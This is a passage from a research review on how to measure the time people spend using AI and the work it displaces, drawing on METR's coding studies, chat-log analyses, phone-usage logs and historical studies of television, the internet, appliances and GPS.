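The recordings also show what developers did within each working hour, which ordinary diaries don't record. Becker and colleagues had people watch 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the developers' total time, and label the developer's activity to within about ten seconds. The labels distinguished 27 activities, including writing code, reading code, writing a prompt, waiting for the AI, and cleaning up its output. They analysed 84 hours after dropping recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or a large mismatch with the developer's reported time.

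When AI was available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent some of that time instead on prompting, waiting for the AI (about 4% of their total time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

This is displacement measured within paid work, in the direction that people who worry about lost practice would expect. But it comes from a limited set of tasks, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers didn't record small changes they made after review. The labels also don't distinguish careful checking from staring at the screen. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, but that is another self-report, and the recordings can't confirm or refute it.

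The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The trial tested tools from early 2025 on developers who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up even this group. METR announced a redesign of the experiment in February 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is more likely to last, because better tools do not make it easier to imagine working without them. But that finding is based on only 16 people, so it does not establish that today's users are wrong by the same 39 percentage points, or even in the same direction.

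### Three times faster, by their own account

In May 2026, METR published a survey, conducted between February and April, of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

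METR had expected people to report larger gains in speed than in value, because AI changes which tasks people take on. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so the academic could honestly report working 3.9 times faster. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a small website, so the value of the week's work rose by less than that.

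This is a problem for studies of displacement. The answer implies that AI saved 116 hours, but a time diary would not show them, because there were only 40 hours to spend. National surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may have the same problem on a larger scale.

METR could do little to check the answers. It removed ten people whose own answers were badly inconsistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

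METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their reports more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Their work may also differ from the other groups' work.

The survey's median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Everyone gave all three answers in one sitting, so the apparent trend shows only how people now think their work has changed. Asking the same people again each year would at least show whether their expectations came true.

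Even an accurate report of time saved would be hard to interpret if people are losing skill. Becker and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on AI may get slower at working without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes with an AI agent both this year and next, but the time she would need alone rises from 90 minutes to 120 because she is out of practice. Her true saving doubles from 30 minutes to 60 only because she has lost skill, but a survey would record it as a greater benefit from the agent.

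### Which comparisons each kind of report can bear

Diaries can be used to compare the averages of large groups, or of the same population in different years, as long as the coding rules stay the same. One day's diary is too rough to show which of two engineers practises more. Diaries are also likely to undercount the total time spent on brief AI use, however many people take part.

Recall questions are good enough to separate people who hardly use AI from people who use it for much of the day, especially if they ask about the past week, but they are a poor basis for stating how many hours anyone uses it. A study relating hours of use to skill should collect logs from at least some of its participants to check how large the reporting errors are and whether weaker performers make different ones. Parry and colleagues suggest building known errors into the analysis, which is sensible but requires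 that someone has measured them.

Researchers should not use answers to counterfactual questions to calculate hours saved. They can instead ask people to time their tasks and decide at random when those people may use AI, as Becker and colleagues did. The answers may still be useful for comparing tasks. In the trial, AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, so they had some idea of where it would help.

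People's beliefs about AI's effect are also worth measuring because they influence how much work people hand over to it. An engineer who thinks her agent saves her two hours a day will probably keep giving it the debugging, even if she is wrong.

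## What usage logs capture and what they miss

Usage logs do not depend on users' memory. But they record events, such as unlocking a phone or sending a prompt, and researchers need rules to convert those events into minutes. Different rules can produce quite different time estimates from the same log.

### From events to minutes

Culverhouse, Adair and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, collected phone logs from American parents and other caregivers. Android users installed an app called Chronicle, which copies the phone's own log of timestamped events. The researchers timed each session from unlock to lock and added up the sessions for each day. They assumed any session longer than six hours was an error and counted it as ten minutes, which affected 9 of 64,644 sessions. They also dropped any day with a gap of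 more than 12 hours between events, because the app had probably stopped recording.

Apple doesn't give outside apps this much detail, so iPhone users sent in a daily screenshot of their Screen Time summary, and a program read the hours off the bar chart. The program's totals differed from Apple's by less than three minutes a day on average, but nobody outside Apple can check what Apple counts as screen time.

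Browsing panels, whose members let a company record the websites they visit, show when a page loaded but often not when the person stopped reading it. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, had the same problem with TikTok, because their data showed only when each video appeared. They counted videos as part of one session unless at least five minutes passed between them. Changing the limit to 10 or 15 minutes made little difference. The choice of limit might matter much more for AI, since someone can easily spend ten minutes reading a long answer or waiting for an agent.

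Workplace software records when people send emails, join meetings and edit documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 56 large firms gave randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft, researchers used these records to compare the email, meetings and documents of workers with and without Copilot.

Random assignment makes gaps in the records less serious. If the software misses a tenth of everyone's writing time, the percentage difference between the two groups is still right. But an assistant can also change how much the records miss. If a worker skips a meeting and reads an AI summary of it, their recorded meeting time falls, but the minutes spent reading may not be recorded anywhere.

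### Matching conversations to a time diary

Chat transcripts reveal more about purpose than these other logs because people tell the AI what they want. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts to compare AI use with the American Time Use Survey. Its sample contains about 15 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the Gemini API, through which other software uses the model.

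Software first removes personal details, and a Gemini model classifies each interaction as work or non-work. The model then summarises the interactions, and a clustering program groups similar summaries, discarding any group with fewer than ten users. Gemini matches each of the remaining 550,000 or so groups to a task in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, if the interactions were for work, or to an activity code from the time-use survey if they were not.

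More than 86% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode were unrelated to work. For the United States, Iscenko and colleagues compared each activity's share of these conversations with its share of the time Americans spend awake and not working. Education's share of conversations was 5.8 times its share of time. The ratio was almost 20 for government services and civic obligations, such as taxes and licences, and about 1/18 for eating and drinking.

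These ratios show where people turn to AI, but not whether it saved them time. Someone who asks Gemini about a tax form for two minutes may finish the form sooner, or may learn that they have two more to fill in. Iscenko and colleagues similarly say they use the time-use figures only to adjust for how much attention each activity gets anyway. A ratio can also be large because people spend very little time on the activity, as with government services.

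Usage logs don't show how much time anyone saved, so one estimate of what AI is worth to American households is based on assumed savings of between 0.5% and 5% of the 17.8 hours a week that Americans spend on productive household tasks. This gives a value of between $15 billion and $149 billion a year, and the whole of that tenfold range comes from the assumption.

The activity codes are also uncertain. Nobody knows the true code for a real conversation, so Iscenko and colleagues tested their system on artificial conversations that Gemini had written about known activities. The system was right 73% of the time with 17 broad categories, 43% with 108 narrower ones and 24% with the 456 most detailed. That last figure is far above the 0.2% expected from random guessing, but too low for tracking a particular activity. Some errors are unavoidable because users leave out details that the codes depend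 on. For example, the survey has separate codes for children inside and outside the household, but a person who wants help with a Lego set rarely mentions whether the child lives with them. Accuracy may also be lower on real conversations, because the same AI model both wrote and sorted the artificial ones.

In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) hope that ATLAS will offer a timely way to monitor changes in household activity. In official figures, most detailed activities changed by only around five minutes over the two decades before 2024. ATLAS can produce numbers faster, but a change in those numbers can have several causes. If conversations about cooking double, people might be cooking more, more cooks might be using AI, or the same cooks might be asking more questions about each recipe.

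### A share of conversations is not a share of minutes

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, separate these possibilities with a formula:

chats about a task = how much of the task people do × share of it done with AI × chats needed each time

Working out how much time people spent requires one more number, the human minutes per chat, which chat logs rarely contain. Suppose a company uses AI for two tasks in a week:

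| | Polishing emails | Reviewing code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Times done | 800 | 50 |
| Share done with AI | 25% | 80% |
| Chats each time | 2 | 1 |
| **Total chats** | **400** | **40** |
| Human minutes per chat | 1 | 30 |
| **Total human minutes** | **400** | **1,200** |

At this company, emails account for 91% of the chats, but code review accounts for 75% of the time. A researcher with only the chat log would conclude that the company uses AI mainly for emails, and might never look at the reviewers, whose judgement matters more.

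Companies count chats differently. According to Bick and colleagues, each message counts as a chat in the OpenAI data, while a whole conversation counts as one in the Anthropic data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which analyses conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, divides each conversation equally among the activities it contains. If someone spends two minutes looking up a figure and forty minutes drafting a report in the same conversation, each activity counts as half a conversation. On average, a conversation contained 1.68 activities that the user wanted to accomplish and 3.26 that Copilot carried out, so the results also depend on whose activities are counted.

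The time an AI model spends on a task is no better a measure of human time. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a mathematical paper about a machine-learning algorithm, lists 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro and just over 64 hours of response time, a total that excludes human work. One conversation with a single prompt took five minutes, and another took an hour and a half. The researchers could have spent those hours checking earlier steps of the proof or sleeping.

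### When every task looks like editing

Bick and colleagues also tested whether chat logs and surveys agree about what people use AI for at work. They surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers gave their occupation, saw the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for it, and ticked the tasks they did and the ones they regularly used AI for. The researchers sorted the answers into 332 activities and compared each activity's share of AI use in the survey with its share in published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

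The survey's shares correlated only weakly with those from OpenAI (0.11), Anthropic (0.34) and Microsoft (0.10). The companies' data also correlated weakly with each other (0.08 to 0.38).

A few very general activities caused most of the disagreement. "Edit written materials or documents" made up 15.1% of OpenAI's chats but 0.1% of AI use in the survey, and O\*NET lists it for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. The ten largest activities made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

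Bick and colleagues think this happens because the software that sorts chats usually can't identify the user's job from the conversation. In their example, an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a research project. O\*NET would classify this as researching a topic in the professor's field, but the software detects only data analysis and assigns an activity that belongs to other occupations. They warn that studies using chat logs to estimate which occupations use AI most are therefore likely to be inaccurate.

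This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the survey is accurate. Workers could tick only the tasks on their list, and most people who edit, professionally or not, didn't have "editing" on theirs, so the survey's tiny figure for editing is partly a result of its design. The Anthropic data also date from March 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks. The survey and the logs agree more closely in their rankings than in their shares, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57.

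With only nine broad categories, the survey's correlation rises to 0.58 with OpenAI's data and 0.56 with Anthropic's, but only to 0.20 with Microsoft's. Bick and colleagues suggest using chat logs to count basic activities, such as writing or looking things up, rather than detailed occupational tasks. Researchers studying lost practice would still have to ask people about purpose, because "editing" could mean revising a legal argument or a party invitation.

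### Counting human time in coding transcripts

METR tried to measure human time directly from transcripts. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, it calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

METR estimated how long work took with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR used one AI model to summarise the transcripts and another to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts.

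The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, partly because people choose tasks that suit the agent and take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For eight pieces of one person's work, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for things that person would not otherwise have done. METR compared the AI's estimates with 34 human ones, and they were usually within a factor of two or three but mostly too high.

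The person with the highest time savings factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for everyone else. Running agents in parallel may really save more time. But METR has said of a newer experiment that its measurements of time per task are unreliable for developers who work this way, so this person's time savings are also the hardest to measure.

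The ten-minute rule can count less time for careful reading than for rubber-stamping, even when the reading takes longer. The payments engineer spends 50 minutes reading the agent's change and finds that it charges some customers twice. If she types nothing until she reports the fault, the rule counts ten minutes. Later, she spends half an hour approving changes because a second AI has passed them. If she types a brief approval in each ten-minute window, the rule counts all 30 minutes.

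The rule can also overcount, since a message that takes five seconds to type adds ten minutes. METR only wanted to know roughly whether people were saving a little time or a lot. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of practice.

Other researchers use assumptions to estimate what people did between logged events. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) reconstructs human effort from 483 prompts to coding agents by estimating how long the person spent reading before each one. The estimate depends on the length of the AI's last response, an assumed reading speed and an assumed fraction that the person read. At 225 words a minute, a 900-word response takes four minutes to read in full, but only 80 seconds if the person reads a third of it. Researchers studying oversight can't assume that fraction, because they need to measure it.

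Finished code is an even less direct record of effort. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate the effort behind thousands of code changes, and had to exclude six in which developers had brought in code from elsewhere or restored code they had deleted. The models received one change at a time, so they would have counted that code as new work.

### What leaves no record

The engineer spends 40 minutes at a whiteboard deciding how payments should recover from an outage, which is probably the best practice she gets all afternoon. Her computer's logs don't record it, except perhaps as a meeting in her calendar. If she works out the cause of a bug on the train home, the logs show only that she fixed it quickly the next morning.

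Chat logs can't show what work people have stopped doing, because they begin when someone starts using AI. If an engineer hands debugging to an AI agent, her chat history records the debugging she delegates but not how often she used to debug by herself. Records from code editors and other office software often go back further, which makes them more useful for measuring displacement.

Many people use several AI services. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude looks like a lost user in one company's data and a new user in the other's. ATLAS leaves out the AI features in Google's office software and the AI summaries above ordinary search results, and METR's transcripts leave out chatbots and every coding agent except Claude Code.

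Usage logs omit people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of workers used it. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in whether someone used AI, while the task and the person's identity together explained 44%. Researchers can't tell from a log of AI users why one reviewer relies on an agent while a colleague avoids it.

For a study of oversight, the most serious gap in usage logs is whether people judge what the AI gives them, though transcripts contain some clues. Iscenko and colleagues sorted work conversations by what the user wanted, such as having AI do a whole task, draft part of it, or review something a person had written. They call this sorting preliminary. Users asked AI to do the whole task in fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work, compared with more than a quarter of those about routine mental work. Sorting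 conversations this way could separate the engineer, who has the agent write her code, from the colleague who asks it to find faults in his.

A transcript can't show whether an engineer reads what the agent writes. In METR's analysis, moving on to something new without complaining counts as a sign that the agent succeeded, even if the engineer has missed a bug such as a double charge. Anthropic checks its labels for Claude Code sessions against automatic records of code changes, and more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code did contain such changes. This is a good check on what the agent did, but there is no similar record of what the user thought about.

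### Who shares their logs, and for how long

A company can analyse its own logs without recruiting participants. But ATLAS protects users' privacy by replacing their identifiers and grouping their conversations, so nobody can link a person's AI use to their score on an unaided test. Researchers who need that link have to ask people for their logs, and many people don't provide them.

Griffiths and colleagues cite compliance rates of only 13% to 35% in studies where people had to find and upload their own phone records. In their TikTok study, participants had to request their data from the company and wait 2 to 14 days. The effort can be worthwhile because logs can reveal differences that self-reports hide. Among people who said they used TikTok "sometimes", one had received 99 videos in the past month and another 19,526.

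Automatic collection seems to produce more complete data than daily screenshots, at least once people have agreed to it. Culverhouse and colleagues obtained seven consecutive complete days from 93.5% of the Android users who had provided any data, but from only 61.7% of the iPhone users. The Android app ran automatically, with no direct payment, while iPhone users had to send a screenshot every day and were paid $5 for each daily survey that included one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some Android users took part for 30 days, while iPhone users took part for only 14 and so had fewer chances to complete a full week. The iPhone users who did complete one were more likely to be white and to have a college degree than those who didn't.

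Compliance could easily be lower for AI chats, which may contain an employer's code or questions about the user's health. People who let an agent do most of their work might be especially reluctant to share their logs.

How many days researchers need depends on how much each person's use varies from day to day. They measure this with a reliability score, *r*, which is the share of the variation in daily use that comes from lasting differences between people. The reliability of an average over *k* days is:

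reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For total screen time on Android phones, one day of logs had a reliability of 0.69 and two days had 0.82, just above the usual target of 0.8. Culverhouse and colleagues recommend three days to be safe, including one at the weekend, when people used their phones about 16 minutes less.

Three days would probably not be enough to measure AI use reliably. Culverhouse and colleagues warn that their result covers only total screen time within a single week, and that particular uses may need more days. For example, an engineer might review agents' code all Tuesday and not at all on Wednesday. If one day's reliability were 0.3, researchers would need ten days of data to reach 0.8. They should estimate one-day reliability in a small pilot, separately for each use they care about.

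### Choosing and combining methods

| | Time diary | Recall question | Usage log | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | The whole day, but misses brief AI use | Whatever the question names | One device or service, often for weeks | Everything on one screen |
| **Precision** | Good for group averages, rough for one person's day | Poor for hours, fair for telling light from heavy use | Exact event times, but minutes depend on rules | Within seconds |
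| **Purpose** | In people's own words | Only if asked | Absent from screen time, partial in chats | Often visible, but attention is not |
| **Cost** | High on paper, lower online | Very low | Low per day once the software works | Very high, because people must watch and label it |
| **Selection** | People willing to record a full day | Almost anyone who answers surveys | Users who agree to share | People whose employers also agree |

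Every participant in a study could answer questions about the past week and keep a diary for a day or two. Logs and screen recordings cost more to collect, so researchers could use them to check a smaller group. Some participants would share logs from all the AI services they use, and a few of those would also record their screens during randomly chosen hours. Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers could see whether people who share their logs differ from those who refuse.

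Researchers can match these records by clock time. The log might show that the engineer sent prompts at 2:00 and 2:48, while her diary shows that she was reading the agent's change in between, and the recording shows that she scrolled slowly through the payment code and stopped at the retry. Becker and colleagues had people label screen recordings in this way, but a diary would add why the person was doing the work and what happened away from the screen.

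Researchers could then use the recordings to correct the logs, but they would need to estimate separate corrections for close readers and skimmers, which requires recordings of both. Suppose the recordings show that engineers spend an average of 25 minutes on review for every ten logged. Multiplying everyone's logged time by 2.5 would give the right average but hide the differences between engineers. One who reads closely might spend 50 minutes for every ten logged, and one who clicks "approve" might spend only ten, but both would appear to spend 25 after the correction.

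## What television, the internet and earlier tools displaced

Television is the best-documented case of a new technology taking over people's time, because in a few places researchers measured how people spent their days before it arrived. They faced much the same problems as anyone comparing AI users with non-users today.

### Norwich before and after

In 1955, fewer than half of people in Britain had regular access to television, so *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958) could compare children who had a set at home with children who didn't. The researchers tested 4,500 children aged 10–11 and 13–14 in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They paired each viewer with a non-viewer of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class, from the same classroom where possible. After they dropped children they couldn't match and children who often watched at other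 people's homes, 1,854 remained.

Each day for a week, the children wrote down at school everything they had done between leaving school and going to bed. Nobody had told them that the researchers were interested in television, so they had no reason to overstate or understate their viewing. Viewers watched for 11 to 13 hours a week, more than they spent on any other leisure activity.

The matched families had similar incomes, but one family in each pair had bought a television and the other had spent the money on something else. Viewers also went to Sunday school less often than their matched partners, though this doesn't show that television was the cause.

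A new transmitter in Norwich let Himmelweit and colleagues check whether viewers had differed from non-viewers before they had television. They gave the same questionnaires to about 2,200 children there while hardly any family had a set. A year later, they compared the children whose families had since bought one with matched children whose families hadn't, 370 in all. The future viewers had been going to Sunday school less even before the set arrived, because the families who bought televisions early tended to be less religious.

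Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI, because engineers who adopt an agent early may already have avoided debugging more than their colleagues.

The effects of heavy viewing were hard to isolate for a similar reason. The 30% of children who watched most were often shy and ill at ease with other children. Himmelweit and colleagues thought these traits were more likely to cause heavy viewing than to result from it, though long hours of viewing probably made them worse.

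Teachers' impressions could not replace a comparison of viewers with non-viewers. Half of the teachers surveyed named morning tiredness and poor concentration among television's three most important effects. But when class teachers rated individual children's concentration, viewers did no worse than non-viewers. Teachers had presumably overlooked the tired children who didn't have televisions.

### What children gave up

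Himmelweit and colleagues concluded that children most readily make time for television by dropping activities that meet the same need less well. They called this functional similarity, though later researchers usually call it functional equivalence.

Two activities that look alike can meet different needs. Younger children went to the cinema to see films, so they went less once they had a television at home. Teenagers went partly to meet their friends away from their parents. They cut back only a little at first, and those who had owned a television for a year went as often as teenagers without one.

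Radio listening fell the most. The future viewers in Norwich had been keener listeners than their partners, but they almost stopped listening once they had a television. Those who still listened chose things like sports commentary, discussions and music, and watched plays on television instead.

Children also lost time that had no particular purpose, such as hanging around with other children or doing nothing much alone. Time spent on hobbies and organised activities fell much less. A survey that asked only about named activities would probably have missed this, since few questionnaires ask how long people spend doing nothing in particular. The diaries showed it because the children had to account for the whole evening.

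The same-need principle fits adults less well. In Szalai's 12-country diaries from 1965, television owners watched for nearly 90 minutes a day, or about ten hours a week. They spent about 60% less time listening to the radio, 53% less at the cinema and 30% less reading books and magazines than people without a set, but these reductions totalled only two and a half hours a week. Owners also spent about two and a half hours a week less on social life outside the home, and nearly four hours less on sleep, grooming, gardening, laundry and other activities outside their free time.

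Only about a quarter of the viewing time came from activities that clearly met the same need. Supporters of the principle can account for some of the lost visits to friends by suggesting that people on a screen are a kind of company, but if needs are defined that loosely, almost any result would fit. The principle is more useful when researchers write down in advance which activities they expect to shrink.

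The 1965 figures also compare owners with non-owners at a single moment. The pattern held after adjusting for age and education, but that adjustment may have missed other differences between the groups. The Norwich families were matched on more characteristics and still differed in their religious habits. This problem is worst where nearly everyone owns a set. In the United States, 95% of people already did, so the remaining 5% were probably unusual in other ways.

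### Whether the lost activities came back

Himmelweit and colleagues found that children read fewer books when their families first got a television, especially older children and those of average intelligence. But children who had had a set for several years read as many books as non-viewers. Before getting a television, future viewers read more comics than the non-viewers they were matched with. Afterwards, their comic reading fell to the same level and stayed there.

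The children went back to books without giving up television. Those who had had a set for more than three years watched only about two hours a week less than new viewers. Himmelweit and colleagues think books recovered because television couldn't offer the same choice of subjects, and because serials based on novels led children to read the originals. Comics had no such advantage, because television was a good enough substitute for them.

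A comparison of three similar towns also suggests that some early effects of television fade. One town had received television for five years, one for a year, and one not at all. Television displaced social activities when it first arrived, but children in both towns that had it eventually took them up again.

The evidence that reading recovers is weaker than the evidence that it initially falls. The Norwich study lasted only a year, so Himmelweit and colleagues inferred the recovery by comparing new viewers with other children who had had television for years. Families who bought a set in 1951 may have differed from those who bought one in 1954, just as early buyers in Norwich differed from their neighbours. To be confident that reading recovers, researchers would have to follow the same children for several years.

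None of this shows what people do when they use a technology less. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign some people to give it up, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. AI researchers have begun to copy this design. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more of other people. People can change how they spend their time that quickly because they only have to decide to, but a skill that has faded over years may take much longer to recover.

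Some effects are also slow to appear, so a study that ends too early can miss them. In 1965, television owners spent about as much time on newspapers as non-owners did, so television did not seem to be displacing newspaper reading. But one of the largest losses came over the following decades, as Americans spent steadily less time reading newspapers, perhaps because television news had become a better substitute.

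### The town without television

The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams avoided the problem of unusual early buyers. In 1973, she learned of a town of 658 people in British Columbia that still had no television reception. McMillen explains in *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a comic about the research, that mountains blocked the signal and that residents had petitioned to get it. Some had already bought sets. They lacked television because of where they lived, not because they disliked it.

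Williams compared a town without television, which the study called Notel, with two towns that already had it. According to Preston's (1987) review of the resulting book, the researchers tested reading, thinking, aggression and community life about six months before television arrived in Notel and again two years later.

Before television reached Notel, children there were better at coming up with ideas than children in the other towns. Two years after it arrived, they had dropped to the same level, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Before television, Notel's adults also solved creative-thinking problems faster than adults elsewhere, and kept trying longer when they couldn't solve them. *Does television impair intellect?* (2007), a blog's notes on the research literature, mentions a study of television's arrival in Canada in which second graders' reading scores fell.

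The persistence result is relevant to oversight because a reviewer looking for a subtle fault has to keep going. But the experiment relies on one small town, Notel. A school serving 658 people may have only one second-grade teacher, and if she left in 1974, reading scores could have fallen for that reason. Comparing Notel with the other two towns would reveal a province-wide change, but it wouldn't separate the effect of television from that of another change that affected only Notel.

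### Television and test scores

Studies of many more children have generally found much smaller effects on learning. In a review reported by Education Week (1988), Anderson and Collins concluded that heavy viewing might slightly harm reading, perhaps mainly when children are first learning to read. They judged any such effect trivial compared with the influence of time spent reading books and of families' attitudes to reading. In a 1981 review, Hornik had found that children who watched more television read less well, but had found little or no evidence that television had displaced reading or similar activities.

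*Television, Reading, and Reading Achievement* reports a study that followed children for three years. As in earlier research, simple correlations between viewing and reading achievement were strong and negative. The links became weaker and more ambiguous as the researchers refined the analysis to account for measurement error and for how little children's habits and skills changed from year to year. A child who reads badly and watches a lot of television in the first year will usually do both in the third, so viewing and reading achievement can be correlated every year even if neither has affected the other.

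Correlations of this kind helped make television a popular explanation for the fall in average verbal SAT scores in the 1970s, as Shapiro notes in the introduction to *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* The paper uses the fact that television reached some American cities years before others. An extra year of television before starting school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. Even a loss of that size for each of three preschool years would leave the average pupil at about the 46th percentile.

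The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families mainly spoke a language other than English, whose mothers hadn't finished high school, or who were not white. Himmelweit and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain, where younger children of below-average ability gained as much general knowledge from television as they would normally pick up in four or five months. Grammar-school pupils with television knew slightly less than the pupils they were matched with who had none, because they had given up some reading and radio to watch it.

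Britain's more recent switch to digital television fits the same pattern. *Television, time use and academic achievement* uses the fact that the switch happened region by region. It made people watch more television, yet pupils' results improved, most of all in the weakest schools. This may be because television displaced something even less useful for schoolwork.

The value of an hour of television depends a lot on what the child watching would have done otherwise. The same is probably true of an hour of work that an engineer delegates to an AI agent.

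### The internet changed habits more than hours

Many researchers expected the internet to affect social life as television had, and the first studies seemed to support this. In 1998, Kraut and colleagues reported that people in their HomeNet panel became less socially involved as they used the internet more. Two national surveys soon afterwards also found that users socialised less and watched less television. But in 2002, Kraut and colleagues reported in a follow-up that the earlier result had reversed.

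One plausible reason is that the internet had changed. In the mid-1990s, few of a new user's friends were likely to be online, so time at the computer was mostly time away from them. A few years later, many more of them were online. A panel study can follow the same people while the technology they use changes, and this is a bigger problem with AI.

Later diary studies mostly did not find the expected displacement. Six national studies in the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands found few consistent differences between internet users and non-users once researchers adjusted for background. A one-year British panel with week-long diaries gave similar results, and it is much stronger evidence than a one-time survey. Internet users even tended to read more than non-users.

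The American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2007 shows how a comparison within one day can mislead. Adults who used a computer or the internet in their own time on the diary day did the equivalent of about six hours a week less paid work than those who didn't. People have more time to go online on a day off, and some of those at work had probably used the internet enough there, so the gap doesn't show that the internet displaced paid work. Much of the difference in childcare arose because fewer of the internet users had children at home.

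The internet also took up too little time to displace much. Americans were spending almost ten times as many hours on television. These diaries predate the spread of smartphones, so they provide little evidence of what people give up for the internet now.

Even so, by 2004 the internet had become the main source of information about health and jobs in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. People hadn't cut back on older sources for these purposes. If AI follows this pattern, people could come to rely on it for important decisions while their time diaries hardly change.

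Researchers can also miss displacement if they count activities instead of hours. *Screen media activity does not displace other recreational activities* analysed 9- and 10-year-old Americans at a single point in time and measured whether they took part in activities such as sport, music and art. A boy who used to play football five times a week and now plays once would still count as taking part. The study can show that children with more screen time haven't dropped these activities altogether, but it can't support the title's broader claim that screen time doesn't displace them.

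### Washing machines and more washing

People bought household appliances to save time. In 1965, families in Eastern Europe had far fewer appliances and cars than families in the West, but in Szalai's diaries people in both regions spent about the same time on housework and travel. Westerners seem to have used the machines to wash more clothes and travel farther.

Total time is the product of two things:

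time on laundry = number of loads × time per load

Suppose a washing machine cuts the work of each load from 60 minutes to 20. If the family then washes three times as many loads because everyone expects a clean shirt every day, it spends as much time on laundry each week as it did before.

Coyle and colleagues take a more favourable view, crediting washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators with giving women more leisure and letting them take paid jobs. In American time diaries, women's housework fell by 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2007, while their paid work rose by 7 hours.

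But appliances were only one possible cause. Men were doing about four more hours of housework a week by the end of that period. Families could also pay others to do more of it. Coyle and colleagues report that services such as childcare, home healthcare and food services grew from about 11% of American nonfarm jobs in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Some women may also have taken jobs first, then dropped chores such as ironing sheets because they no longer had time.

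Both accounts could be right about different periods. An appliance makes each job quicker, and the household then decides whether to use the time saved to get clothes cleaner or to do something else. A paid job gives people a strong reason to do something else. The diaries record the hours but not how clean the house was, so they can't show how much each explanation matters.

Television may have absorbed freed time much as higher standards did. Between 1965 and 1975, working-age Americans gained about five hours of free time a week, and their viewing rose by about as much. These are averages, so they don't prove that the same people spent their new free time watching television, but very little of the gain seems to have gone to other activities.

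At the payments company, the agent might halve the time it takes to produce a code change. If managers then ask for twice as many changes, the engineer's working day will be as long as before. Researchers who measure only working hours will wrongly conclude that the agent saves no time, so they should also count what people produce.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

Television competes with practice for time. Calculators and satellite navigation do part of the task itself, which makes them a closer comparison with AI.

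The two calculator reviews that Margondai and colleagues cite, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), found that students who used calculators got better at both calculating and solving problems, contrary to a simple "use it or lose it" rule.

However, schools protect skills unusually well. Pupils with calculators still have arithmetic lessons, and a teacher corrects their mistakes. The reviews don't show what happens to an accountant who hasn't done long division for 20 years. An engineer with an AI agent may be more like the accountant, because her employer pays her to ship code and probably doesn't schedule lessons in debugging.

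Satellite navigation gives more reason for concern. Margondai and colleagues report that Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found poorer spatial memory among habitual GPS users, and a steeper decline over three years. This kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain people use to build mental maps of places.

A before-and-after measurement is better than a single comparison, but the participants had chosen how much to use GPS. Poor health, for example, could make someone both rely on GPS more and lose memory faster. To rule out such explanations, researchers would have to assign people to drive with or without GPS and test them again much later.

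Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and the change in spatial memory. They build a mathematical model of how people lose skills, and treat this figure as consistent with a 30% loss of ability over the three years. But a correlation doesn't measure how much anyone lost. It could still be −0.68 if the heaviest users had lost 2% of their spatial memory and the lightest 1%. The result suggests that heavier users declined more, but doesn't show whether the decline was large enough for them to notice.

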